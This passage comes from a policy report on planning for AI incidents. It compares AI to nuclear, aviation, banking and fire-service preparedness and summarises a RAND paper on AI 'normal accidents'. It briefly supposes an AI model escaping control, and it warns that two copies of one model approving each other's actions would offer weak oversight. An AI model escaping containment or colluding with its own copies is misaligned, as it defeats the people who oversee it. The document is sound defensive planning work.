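| Named lead | The US nuclear annex | Leadership for whoever owns or regulates the source | Nobody has custody of an escaped copy |
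| Legal authority | Banking | Power to step in quickly and keep essential services running | AI has no comparable regulator |
| Means to act | Cybersecurity and public health | Isolation of affected computers and protection of likely victims | Neither expects the hazard to plan ahead |
| Lines of communication | Aviation | Constant contact between operators and a control centre | AI has no control centre |
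| Rehearsal | Reactors | Regular exercises with outside graders | Without licences, nobody can make companies take part |

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) instead compares AI accidents to fires. He expects AI to cause frequent "normal accidents", in Charles Perrow's sense. Most would stay small, but some would spread to other companies or countries. He wants the equivalent of firebreaks to limit the spread and firefighters to respond, with local governments and companies taking part alongside national officials.

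The fire comparison is helpful because a fire service practises on small fires all year and uses the same crews for a large one. Jackson also argues that a country that handles AI accidents well could overtake one that develops advanced AI first. In his illustration, costs just 5% lower are enough. The numbers are invented, so they don't show that this would happen, but the argument might appeal to a government that sees safety planning as a handicap in a race with China.

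### Lessons about institutions and lessons about the hazard

The Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* advises readers not to expect much from simple analogies. It places AI in a history of international rules for new technology that goes back to the International Telegraph Union of 1865.

A planner can sort the lessons by asking whether each would also apply to a flood. Officials facing a flood also need to know who is in charge, and they lose time when a warning goes to an unread inbox. Exercises in any field do little good if nobody fixes the faults they reveal, as Britain and the United States learned from Covid-19. These lessons concern institutions, so there is little reason to think they would differ for AI.

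Lessons about the hazard itself usually don't transfer to AI. Evacuation distances depend on how radiation travels, and quarantine periods depend on how long a disease takes to appear. Neither would make sense in an AI plan, because an escaped model could reach another continent as easily as the next building.

Some lessons transfer only in part. The 10-mile zone around a reactor is specific to radiation, but it also reflects a general principle of deciding in advance whom to protect first. For AI, that could mean listing the hospitals, power companies and water systems that would be first to get warnings and technical help.

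The two-person rule also carries over only in part, and it is easy to misapply. It could help protect model weights from a dishonest employee, but it works only because two people seldom share the same motive or make the same mistake. If a company let two copies of one AI model approve each other's actions, both might have the same fault, and the second check would then add very little.
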